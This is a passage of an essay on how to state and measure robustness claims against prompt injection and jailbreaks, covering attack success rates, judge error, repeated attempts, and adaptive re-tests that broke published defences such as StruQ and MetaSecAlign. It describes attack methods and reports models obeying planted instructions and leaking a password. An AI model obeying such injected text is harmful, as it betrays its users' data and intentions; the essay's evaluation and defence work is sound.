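The scores help because the attacker can see from them when he is getting closer. If a new wording raises the probability of the stock-cube brand from 0.1% to 2%, he knows to continue in that direction, even though the summary still omits the brand. An attacker who saw only the summary would not know that the wording had helped. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but not the other way round.

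They allow the developer to keep a few secrets even in a white-box test, if she can easily replace them and the attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. A new random marker that the assistant generates for each request could qualify. A fixed password in its prompt probably would not, because an attacker might get the assistant to repeat it.

The budget $B$ alone can decide the result. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known automated attack that takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is 256,000 queries, so a claim that allows the attacker 1,000 queries does not cover this attack. The developer should also specify whether practice on a copy of the model counts towards the budget, since an attacker who has practised this way may need only one try at the real model.

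Naor notes that someone with far more computing power than $t$ allows could solve a public challenge by brute force without contradicting the assumption. But this would contradict a second assumption, that no attacker can obtain that much computing power. A developer who sets a budget also makes this second assumption and should justify it.

The safest choice for $G$ is a goal that a simple program can check. In the test for StruQ, a defence that trains a model on examples of injections, the attacker wins if the model abandons its task and prints a fixed phrase such as "HACKED". Real attackers have no use for that phrase, but a model that prints it on an attacker's orders would probably follow more harmful orders too. If the goal is vaguer, a person or another model has to judge whether the attack succeeded, and may judge wrongly.

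The game should also include ordinary requests with no attack, and the claim should state the minimum share of them that the assistant must complete. Otherwise an assistant could win every time by refusing to summarise anything.

Without $\varepsilon$, nobody can say how many successful attacks are too many. The right value depends on how often people will attack the system. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the assistant reads 100,000 planted instructions a day, it could obey 1,000 of them every day without contradicting the claim.

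### Two versions of the soup claim

"This assistant resists prompt injection" could mean either of these claims, or many in between. The brand name Goldpot is made up, so it would not normally appear in a recipe.

| Term | Narrow claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| System $S$ | Version 4.2 with its filter on, summarising one web page at a time | Version 4.2 with any tools that users can connect to it |
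| Attackers $A$ | One named attack program, which sees only the summaries and can add up to 200 words to the page | Any person or program, with white-box access, who can write anything the assistant reads except the user's requests |
| Budget $B$ | 1,000 practice queries per page, then one attempt that counts | One year and $1 million |
| Game $G$ | The attacker wins if the summary contains the word "Goldpot" | The attacker wins if planted instructions make the assistant do anything the user would not want |
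| Limit $\varepsilon$ | 1%, for pages drawn at random from a stated collection of recipes | 0.01% |

A tester could check the narrow claim by running the program on 500 recipes, starting afresh on each one. The program would make 500,000 practice queries, which would cost $5,000 at one cent each. The tester and the developer might agree to reject the claim if the program wins on 11 or more recipes. If the program's true success rate is exactly 1%, the chance of that many wins is about 1.3%. If the true rate is 3%, the test will reject the claim nearly nine times out of ten.

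But if the assistant passes, its users learn only that it withstood one attack program. The claim does not cover a person who reads a few summaries and thinks about them for an hour. The developer could also train the assistant against that program without making it safer against any other attacker.

The broad claim covers nearly everything a user would want to know, but no tester can try every person and every program. The judge would also have to know what users want in situations nobody has foreseen. Measuring even one attacker's success rate could be slow, because it would take many tens of thousands of plays to show that someone wins once in 5,000 plays rather than once in 10,000.

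The broad claim is still falsifiable, and it is easier to refute than the narrow one. Any attack that refuted the narrow claim would also refute the broad one, as would many other attacks. But no test the assistant passes could establish the broad claim.

A good compromise is to keep the goal narrow and the class of attackers as broad as possible. Cryptographers do this with digital signatures. The attacker may use any method that finishes in time $t$, but wins only by producing a valid signature on a message the owner never signed, which a program can check. Likewise, the developer could keep the Goldpot rule but let experienced people attack the assistant for a month with white-box access. The testers still could not try every attack, but any win would be indisputable.

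Nasr and colleagues did something similar with StruQ. They kept the fixed phrase as the goal but used a stronger attacker, a language model that learned from the score of each attempt, and StruQ did not prove robust.

### Why this was easier with pictures

Before language models became common, researchers mostly studied attacks on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. For example, an attacker makes small changes to a photo of a cat so that people still see a cat but the classifier labels it "guacamole". A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, so a pixel with a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 can be set to anything from 92 to 108. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label.

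This rule makes it possible to define robustness with a formula. One that Carlini and colleagues give is, in slightly different notation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') < d} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the classifier. $D$ measures how far the altered picture $x'$ is from the original, $d$ is the limit on that distance, and $L$ is a penalty that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For each picture, the formula finds the largest penalty that an allowed change can cause, then averages these penalties over all pictures. The maximum expresses "for every attacker" in the developer's claim, because no attacker who stays within the limit can do more damage.

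Calculating the maximum exactly would usually take far too long, so researchers search for damaging changes and hope that the worst one they find is close to the maximum. They have often been wrong about this, but they agreed on what they were looking for.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a later version of their paper on adversarial machine learning, that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. One difficulty is that text has no natural limit on how far an attacker may change the input. With pictures the limit served a purpose, because an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog and gets the answer "dog" has not fooled the model. But a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, however someone asks, so researchers let attackers write anything they like. Some successful attacks are then meaningless, such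 as typing out a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it.

Searching for attacks is also harder with text than with images. Gradients show which tiny changes in a pixel's brightness help an attack, but words cannot change in tiny steps, so Rando and colleagues describe searches over text as extremely inefficient and close to random. They report that human experts still find better text attacks than programs do, while programs beat humans on images. A tester who wants to try the strongest attackers therefore has to hire people, who cost more than programs and are harder to compare.

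It is usually clear whether a label is wrong. It is harder to judge whether an output is harmful, and even people need expertise to do it, because a bomb recipe may look dangerous but not work.

Prompt injection is easier to judge than jailbreaking because the attacker often has a definite goal, such as getting the assistant to send an email, and a program can check whether it did. But the attacker can still write anything, and Rando and colleagues conclude that a standard simplified problem for prompt injection is "inherently difficult" to create. That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The 200-word limit in the narrow soup claim is arbitrary, but so is 8/255, and anyone can check whether an attacker has kept to the word limit.

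Rando and colleagues accept that researchers could set limits of this kind for jailbreaks, for instance by letting attackers change only a prefix of fixed length. Most researchers have preferred to study attackers without limits, as in real life. Rando and colleagues see value in this when it reveals a clear and immediate danger, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. But they argue that researchers who want to understand the subject better should work on small, formally defined problems, because people who can't solve those have little hope of solving the larger one.

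### Attackers who may not exist

A precise rule does not guarantee that any real attacker will follow it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this objection to the limit on pixel changes. Well over fifty papers had used nearly the same rules, often citing security as the motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see.

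The papers' most common example was a stop sign slightly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They also describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past a program that looks for copyrighted video. He can crop the picture as obviously as he likes, because his viewers only want to see the fight.

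An attacker may not need to alter a picture. He can submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which will eventually work against any classifier that makes mistakes. Many of the defences against small alterations made more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which made this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that nobody had managed to break under the usual rules. When they changed the background of each image without limit but left the digit readable, the classifier's robustness fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which typically fooled the classifier within about six tries.

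The same can happen with the soup assistant. Suppose the developer's claim covers only hidden instructions and is true. The stock-cube maker can still get his advertisement by publishing a good recipe that openly lists his cubes as an ingredient, because any accurate summary will mention them.

In a reply the next year, Carlini and colleagues agreed that the limit on pixel changes is unrealistic, and that a classifier can withstand small changes and still fail against real attackers. But they argued that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against real attackers, so the artificial test can at least expose weak defences.

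Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. He and two colleagues originally proposed the limit as a toy problem, hoping that solving it would help with more realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues report that this had not happened, because the best solutions directly optimised the artificial measure and did not seem to help against other attacks. In a footnote to their paper, Goodfellow maintains that the toy problem can still be useful as basic research.

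The reply is right as long as real attackers can do everything the artificial attacker can. A vandal who can knock over a stop sign can also put stickers on it, so a classifier that fails against stickers is vulnerable to real attackers. But the artificial attacker sometimes has an advantage that real ones lack, most often white-box access to the model's parameters. A white-box search might find a nonsense string that makes the assistant write "Goldpot", even though nobody who saw only the assistant's summaries would ever have found it. The developer could fairly object that this attack is unrealistic, but she would then be relying on the parameters staying secret, and her claim should state that condition.

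## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Once a developer has stated her claim as a game, a tester can play it many times and report the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the attacker won. The ASR depends on the test setup as well as the assistant. Even with the same assistant, the tester can change the ASR more than tenfold by choosing a different judge or allowing more tries.

### Who decides that an attack worked

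The way to judge whether an attack succeeded that takes the least compute is a text search. Early jailbreak researchers often counted an attack as successful if the model's response did not begin with a stock refusal such as "I cannot help with that". Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy because a response can contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker.

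One paper reported that just translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried the same attack and got mostly empty or incoherent responses, including supposed bomb instructions that contained nothing anyone could act on.

They then paid five people to score 1,361 responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and compared these scores with those of several automated judges. The text search scored responses 0.48 too high on average and tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones. Souly and colleagues found that tricks that get past a model's safety training often make the model less competent, so it agrees to help but writes nonsense. Their own judge, a language model instructed to give refusals zero and score everything else by how specific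 and convincing it is, had an average error of 0.01.

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge whether attacks succeeded. Mu compared six automated judges on 730 responses that people had labelled. The best one, JADES, splits a harmful question into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92% of one set of responses and 95% of the other, and it counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. A judge that gives a single overall verdict agreed with people on only 85.5% of the second set, and about a third of the responses it counted as successes were failures. Each set came from researchers who had also designed one of the six judges. This could have favoured JADES on the set from its own designers, but it also came first on the other set.

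*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them little better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with people on 88% of responses in Mu's first set. The results probably differ mainly because *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The result therefore shows how judges perform on doubtful cases, but gives little indication of how many successful attacks they miss.

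An attacker's search tends to turn up cases that are hard to judge. A program that tries 10,000 variations of a request and keeps every one the judge counts as a success will also collect the judge's mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

Judges can also miss real successes, which makes a system look safer than it is. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same 900 responses and instructions for sorting them into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share sorted as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across the models.

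On another 900 responses, one small model labelled none as compliance, while Bin Safi's reference model labelled 128. Their labels still matched on 78% of the responses, because most were plain refusals. The small model had labelled 96 of the 128 as evasions, probably because many of the attacks disguised the harmful answer as fiction or history. A developer who relied on this judge could sincerely report that no attack had worked. Bin Safi suggests publishing how many responses the judge put in each category, which takes little extra work. The small model's counts of 180 evasions and no compliance would be a good reason to read the evasions.

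Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they also disagree. Bin Safi had pairs of people label about 40 responses from each set, and the pairs agreed on 85% of those from the first set and 79% of those from the second. Reviewers' labels also depend on their instructions. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was willing to help, even if its instructions would not work, whereas Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether the response would be useful to a criminal. A bomb recipe that would not work therefore counts as a successful attack only by the first standard.

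For prompt injection, a program can often judge whether an attack succeeded by checking what the agent did. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) wrote checking rules for 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another that is doing a job such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers. The rules check what the defending model writes because it has no real tools.

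Such rules give the same answer every time, but someone has to choose them. Jain and colleagues found between 97 and 152 successes in the same 945 contests, depending on the rules. The lowest count leaves out contests in which the defending model may have approved code only after someone had repaired it. The highest includes secrets that appeared in places the main rules ignored, such as inside a refusal. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues, published with the machine-learning conference ICML, gives rates that work out to 121 successes. The later paper counts 108, and the difference matches thirteen contests that no longer met the main rules.

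A good rule can catch successful attacks that a search for refusals would miss. In one contest, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to share another user's password, then printed it in full while explaining how to encode passwords.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the tester knows how often her judge is wrong, she can correct the ASR. A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these affect the rate that the tester should expect to observe:

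$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times\text{true} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true})$$

Solving this for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it labels 6% of attacks as successful. The true success rate is then (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. In 10,000 attempts, there would be about 118 real successes, of which the judge would catch 106. It would also wrongly count 494 of the 9,882 failures as successes, so more than four out of five of the 600 reported successes would be false alarms.

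When attacks rarely succeed, the correction is very sensitive to the specificity. In this example, the true rate would be zero if the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, and 2.3% if it were 96%. To estimate a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, people would have to label roughly 1,800 failed attacks. Those attacks should come from the test itself, because a judge's error rate on an older set of responses may be quite different, as the two results for HarmBench suggest.

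The formula works for single attempts. False alarms are a bigger problem when many tries are allowed, because one mistake by the judge is enough for the tester to record a success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that one judge counted 4.4% of a set of responses as successful jailbreaks, while a stricter judge counted 0.3% of the same responses. On the 20 hardest requests, nearly all the successes the lenient judge counted were false alarms, which made up about 1.4% of the responses. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, there is a 76% chance that the judge will call at least one of a hundred harmless responses a success.

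### What the percentage counts

Even with a perfect judge, "attack success rate" can refer to several different quantities. Suppose a tester has 20 recipe pages and ten versions of the stock-cube advertisement. She tries each version five times on each page, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Thirty of them work, so the success rate per attempt is 3%.

All thirty successes happened on four of the 20 pages. If she counts a page as broken when any of its 50 attempts worked, the rate is 20%. This is the rate per scenario within $k$ attempts, where $k$ is 50.

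She could also find the version that worked best on each page and report how often it worked there. Suppose the best versions worked five, three, one and one times out of five on the four broken pages. Averaged over all 20 pages, the success rate for the best attack per scenario is 10%.

The rate per attempt is the right measure for an attacker who plants one advertisement and hopes that many different assistants will read it. The rate within $k$ attempts fits one who can keep trying until something works, and the rate for the best attack fits one who practises in private and then gets a single chance. To measure the rate for the best attack, the tester should choose the best versions using one set of attempts and measure their success on another. If she uses the same attempts for both, the measured rate will usually be too high, because a version that worked once out of five may only have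 been lucky.

It is not always clear whether a published success rate is per attempt or per scenario. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without the extra safeguards. The test had 129 scenarios, and 3.7% does not correspond to a whole number of them, so it is presumably a rate per attempt. When the model reasoned at length, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%.

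Nobody can work out the rate within many attempts from the rate per attempt alone. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed. If every attempt on every page has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

But a 1% rate could also mean that one page in a hundred fools the assistant every time and the other 99 never do. In that case, only 1% of the pages would fool the assistant even after a hundred attempts with each.

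Real systems seem to fall in between. A single try against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every try had independently had that same chance, attackers would have succeeded about 38% of the time within ten tries and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

### What zero successes mean

A tester who sees no successes should not report that the true rate is zero. She can instead report the highest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no successes. For $n$ independent attempts, this 95% upper bound is the $p$ that solves

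$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which is roughly $3/n$. With 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

Suppose the tester made the 720 attempts by trying each of 72 pages ten times. If a page that fails to fool the assistant once will fail every time, she has effectively made only 72 attempts, and the bound rises to about 4%. Repeats usually add some information, because a language model's output varies, so the right figure is probably between this bound and the original one. To get a rough idea of where, she can look at tests in which some attacks succeeded and check whether repeats on the same page tended to give the same result.

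Attackers never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. By the same calculation, they could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, assuming the 129 are a fair sample.

This kind of bound accounts for chance in sampling but not for other errors. Bin Safi's small model counted none of 900 responses as compliance, which would put the upper bound at about 0.3%, but the reference model counted 14% of the same responses as compliance. A bound also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. If all 720 attempts used hidden text on web pages, neither 0.4% nor 4% applies to attacks that use calendar invitations.

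The kind of attack can change within a single test. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, the attacker could try up to 15 times and learn from each reply. None of the 315 opening attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded, which puts an upper bound of just under 1% on their success rate if the attacks were independent. By the fifteenth round, attackers had won 7.9% of those contests. The bound may well have been right for opening attacks, but it didn't cover later attacks, which could draw on the model's earlier replies.

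### Thousands of attacks, or one attack thousands of times

Developers sometimes report that they tested or trained an assistant on thousands of successful attacks. The number is less impressive if most of the attacks use the same trick. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in *PIPETTE*, the study that Zorz later reported on.

He and colleagues used two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. Both attackers are language models that learn by trial and error to write injections. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's injections and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained against.

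The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to break. The strongest of the three methods succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against it, compared with 27.5% against the other copy. Training on the larger collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another way of training.

Although the results are good evidence that a larger collection does not always give a better defence, they give little support to the claim that it usually gives a worse one. Each test had only 40 tasks, all of which, according to Zorz, simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model. The largest gap was 19 broken tasks against 11. The other gaps were one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

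He et al. think the attackers found a few tricks that worked and kept rewording them. One such trick is to tell the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both attackers were rewarded for varying the wording of their injections, but not for using different tricks. RL-Hammer's designers had noticed that it could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked, and grouped the descriptions into a list of basic tricks. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for a separate set of injections that neither attacker had written. As the list grew, the scores soon levelled off, at about 0.2 for RL-Hammer on the first model, which suggests that the attackers had stopped finding new tricks. A third attacker, rewarded for finding new tricks, reached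 about 0.6.

They do not give a count of duplicates, and any count would depend on how finely one distinguishes tricks. But a tester could report how many kinds of attack she tried as well as how many attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, proposes measuring coverage this way, with six broad classes of attack. Reporting both numbers would help readers judge whether 720 attempts are closer to 720 separate pieces of evidence or to six.

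### How rates grow with more attempts

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five malicious tasks, such as sending a stranger a login code or running a harmful program. On a single attempt, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

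If every attempt at every task had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at each task. The average was only 80% because the attacks differed greatly in difficulty. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately. The attacks also differ in the damage they do, since stealing a user's files is much worse than sending a harmless email.

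New attacks raised the success rate more than repeated attempts did. In a simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so choosing attacks that happened to work on the first set does not explain the increase.

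Jain and colleagues measured how attackers' success grew over 15 rounds by counting only the successes up to a given round in their finished contests. The table shows the share of contests the attackers had won by that round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
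| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the researchers stopped the contests after 15 rounds. Opus looks slightly worse than GPT-5.4 after three rounds and slightly better after 15, but the later difference is small enough to be chance.

Most of this growth probably came from learning. In a smaller experiment, an attacker with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when it could not. The formula for independent attempts assumes a constant chance of success, so it cannot describe an attacker that improves.

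The rates in the table are also averages over three attacking models. Against Opus 4.6, one attacker won 14.3% of its contests and another won 2.9%. A developer whose claim covers all three attackers should therefore use 14.3% instead of the 7.9% average.

Large competitions allow many more attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, which refutes any claim that one of these models never obeyed planted instructions in those settings. The models still differed sharply in how many attacks worked.

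Developers have also started to report success rates for repeated attempts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on a test by Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how fast the rate rises with more attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 at one, ten and a hundred attempts show this better, with the rate still climbing steeply after ten.

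### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A developer can test perhaps a thousand attacks, but the assistant may face millions once it is released. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method intended to predict what will happen at the larger scale. It relies on the fact that an attack that fails in testing often still has some chance of working. A model that refuses a request a thousand times may have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it, and a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

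They calculate this chance for every request in a small test and look at the highest values, which tend to follow a regular pattern. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. The developer could then predict a serious problem even if the small test produced no harmful answers.

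The method assumes that the number of zeros shrinks by the same factor each time, though not necessarily by half. In mathematical terms, if only one request in $n$ has a chance of $Q(n)$ or higher, then $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$. Jones and colleagues estimate the factor from the ten highest chances in the small test.

They tested the method on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest chance of success among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. This is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred problem, but not to check whether a rate is below 1%. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

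*Escaping Alignment* describes a similar pattern for attackers who keep trying random variations of the same request. The law it proposes predicted results for up to 10,000 attempts with every judge the researchers used, although the judges disagreed greatly about how many attempts had worked.

Both methods predict what happens when someone makes more attempts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets of requests from the same source, and they point out that real attackers may adapt to the model. A forecast from 900 ready-made requests would not have predicted CAISI's jump from 11% to 81%, which happened because people invented better attacks. A developer can reasonably use such forecasts to estimate how often ordinary misuse will succeed as her assistant gains users, but not as an upper limit on what a determined attacker can do.

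### When two rates can be compared

Developers mostly use success rates to argue that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these comparisons are often meaningless. They consider a comparison sound when the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

They compare the first condition to a medical trial. A trial can't show that a new drug is better by comparing how many patients were alive two years after taking it with how many were alive three years after taking the old one. Jailbreak researchers make similar comparisons. In one paper, researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for an older one, against the same model. They judged a single response to each harmful request for the older method, but for their own they generated 392 responses to each request and judged only the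 most promising one. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often an attacker could succeed without a jailbreak. They sent a model 160 supposedly harmful requests, unchanged, 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 tries each, and most had succeeded on less than 60% of requests. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the unchanged request.

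The second condition can fail because the requests are not really harmful. Some of those 160 asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues think only one clearly did, so a model that answers the other nine may be doing nothing wrong.

A comparison of attack success rates can also fail because the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Suppose two assistants each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. If the judge mostly misses successful attacks on the first assistant and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on the second, it could report rates of 46% and 60%. The second assistant would look worse, although the two are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately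 for each system.

Even a fair comparison may not have a single winner. In one scenario that Jain and colleagues ran 60 times per model, attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret 30 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro only three times. In another, they got Gemini to accept a forged review of a scientific paper 26 times and never succeeded with Opus. On this evidence, Gemini would be the safer choice for storing passwords and Opus for handling conference reviews. An average over scenarios like these would mainly reflect how many of each kind the tester included.

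To show that version 4.3 of her soup assistant is safer than version 4.2, the developer should therefore test both on the same pages with the same number of tries, and let the attacker adapt to each version separately. She should also have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each version. Chouldechova and colleagues don't ask for any of this when a tester only wants to show that a failure is possible, since one genuine successful attack is enough.

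## Re-tests of published defences with attacks built for them

Researchers who invent a defence usually measure for themselves how often attacks on it succeed. Since 2017, other researchers have repeatedly built new attacks for such defences and measured far higher success rates. Sceptics cite this record when they predict that the next defence will fail too. How well the record supports that prediction depends on how the researchers ran the re-tests and which defences they chose.

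### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting pictures that an attacker had altered. Such a detector works alongside an image classifier and rejects suspicious pictures. The designers had mostly tested their detectors on pictures altered to fool the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner looked for alterations that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

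The following year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a subtler mistake. Designers had seen their attacks fail because of what the three called obfuscated gradients, and had concluded that no damaging changes to the input existed. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the classifier. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows gradients fails. But the classifier is no safer, because raising a pixel from 110 to 113 changes the rounded value from 96 to 128. An attacker can find such changes by calculating the gradients as if the rounding were not there.

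In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. This time the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but the attacks were too weak or targeted the wrong part of the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### Twenty defences for language models

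Most researchers who moved to language models went back to testing with fixed lists of attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) published an early re-test, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They attacked eight defences for agents and got past all of them, with success rates consistently above 50%.

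Nasr and colleagues published their re-test of twelve defences that October, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They describe every adaptive attack as the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them, selecting the best and updating whatever produces the next batch. They ran four kinds of attack that work this way:

- A gradient attack calculates which changes of wording should help and tries those. It needs white-box access, and Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable for text, so they used it against only one defence.
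- A reinforcement-learning attack uses a language model that learns from its own scores. It gets five tries in each session, and the researchers adjust the model's parameters after comparing many sessions. They also gave it the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works.
- A search attack keeps a pool of candidates and asks a language model to rewrite some of them. A second model scores each result from 1 to 10. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario.
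- People write attacks by hand, watch what happens and try again.

Five of the twelve defences were not tested as add-ons to other models under the search attack. Against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, failed in every test, as did StruQ. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and travel tasks. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark.

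The fifth, Data Sentinel, has a model repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably taken control of it. The attack learned to write texts that passed this check and redefined the user's task. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

The table shows the other seven, tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with two models. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard injection. Nasr and colleagues ran it themselves, so these figures differ from those in the original papers, most of which reported rates near zero.

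| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search attack | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
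| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model and ran the standard test would therefore have seen a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The search attack broke the same model in three-quarters of the scenarios. When it succeeded against the defended Gemini, it typically needed only 14 to 46 queries.

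Some of the defences still gave partial protection. PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting helped substantially on GPT-5 Mini but hardly at all on Gemini. Most of the original papers had reported that their defences stopped nearly all attacks, which is a much stronger result than a reduction of about a third.

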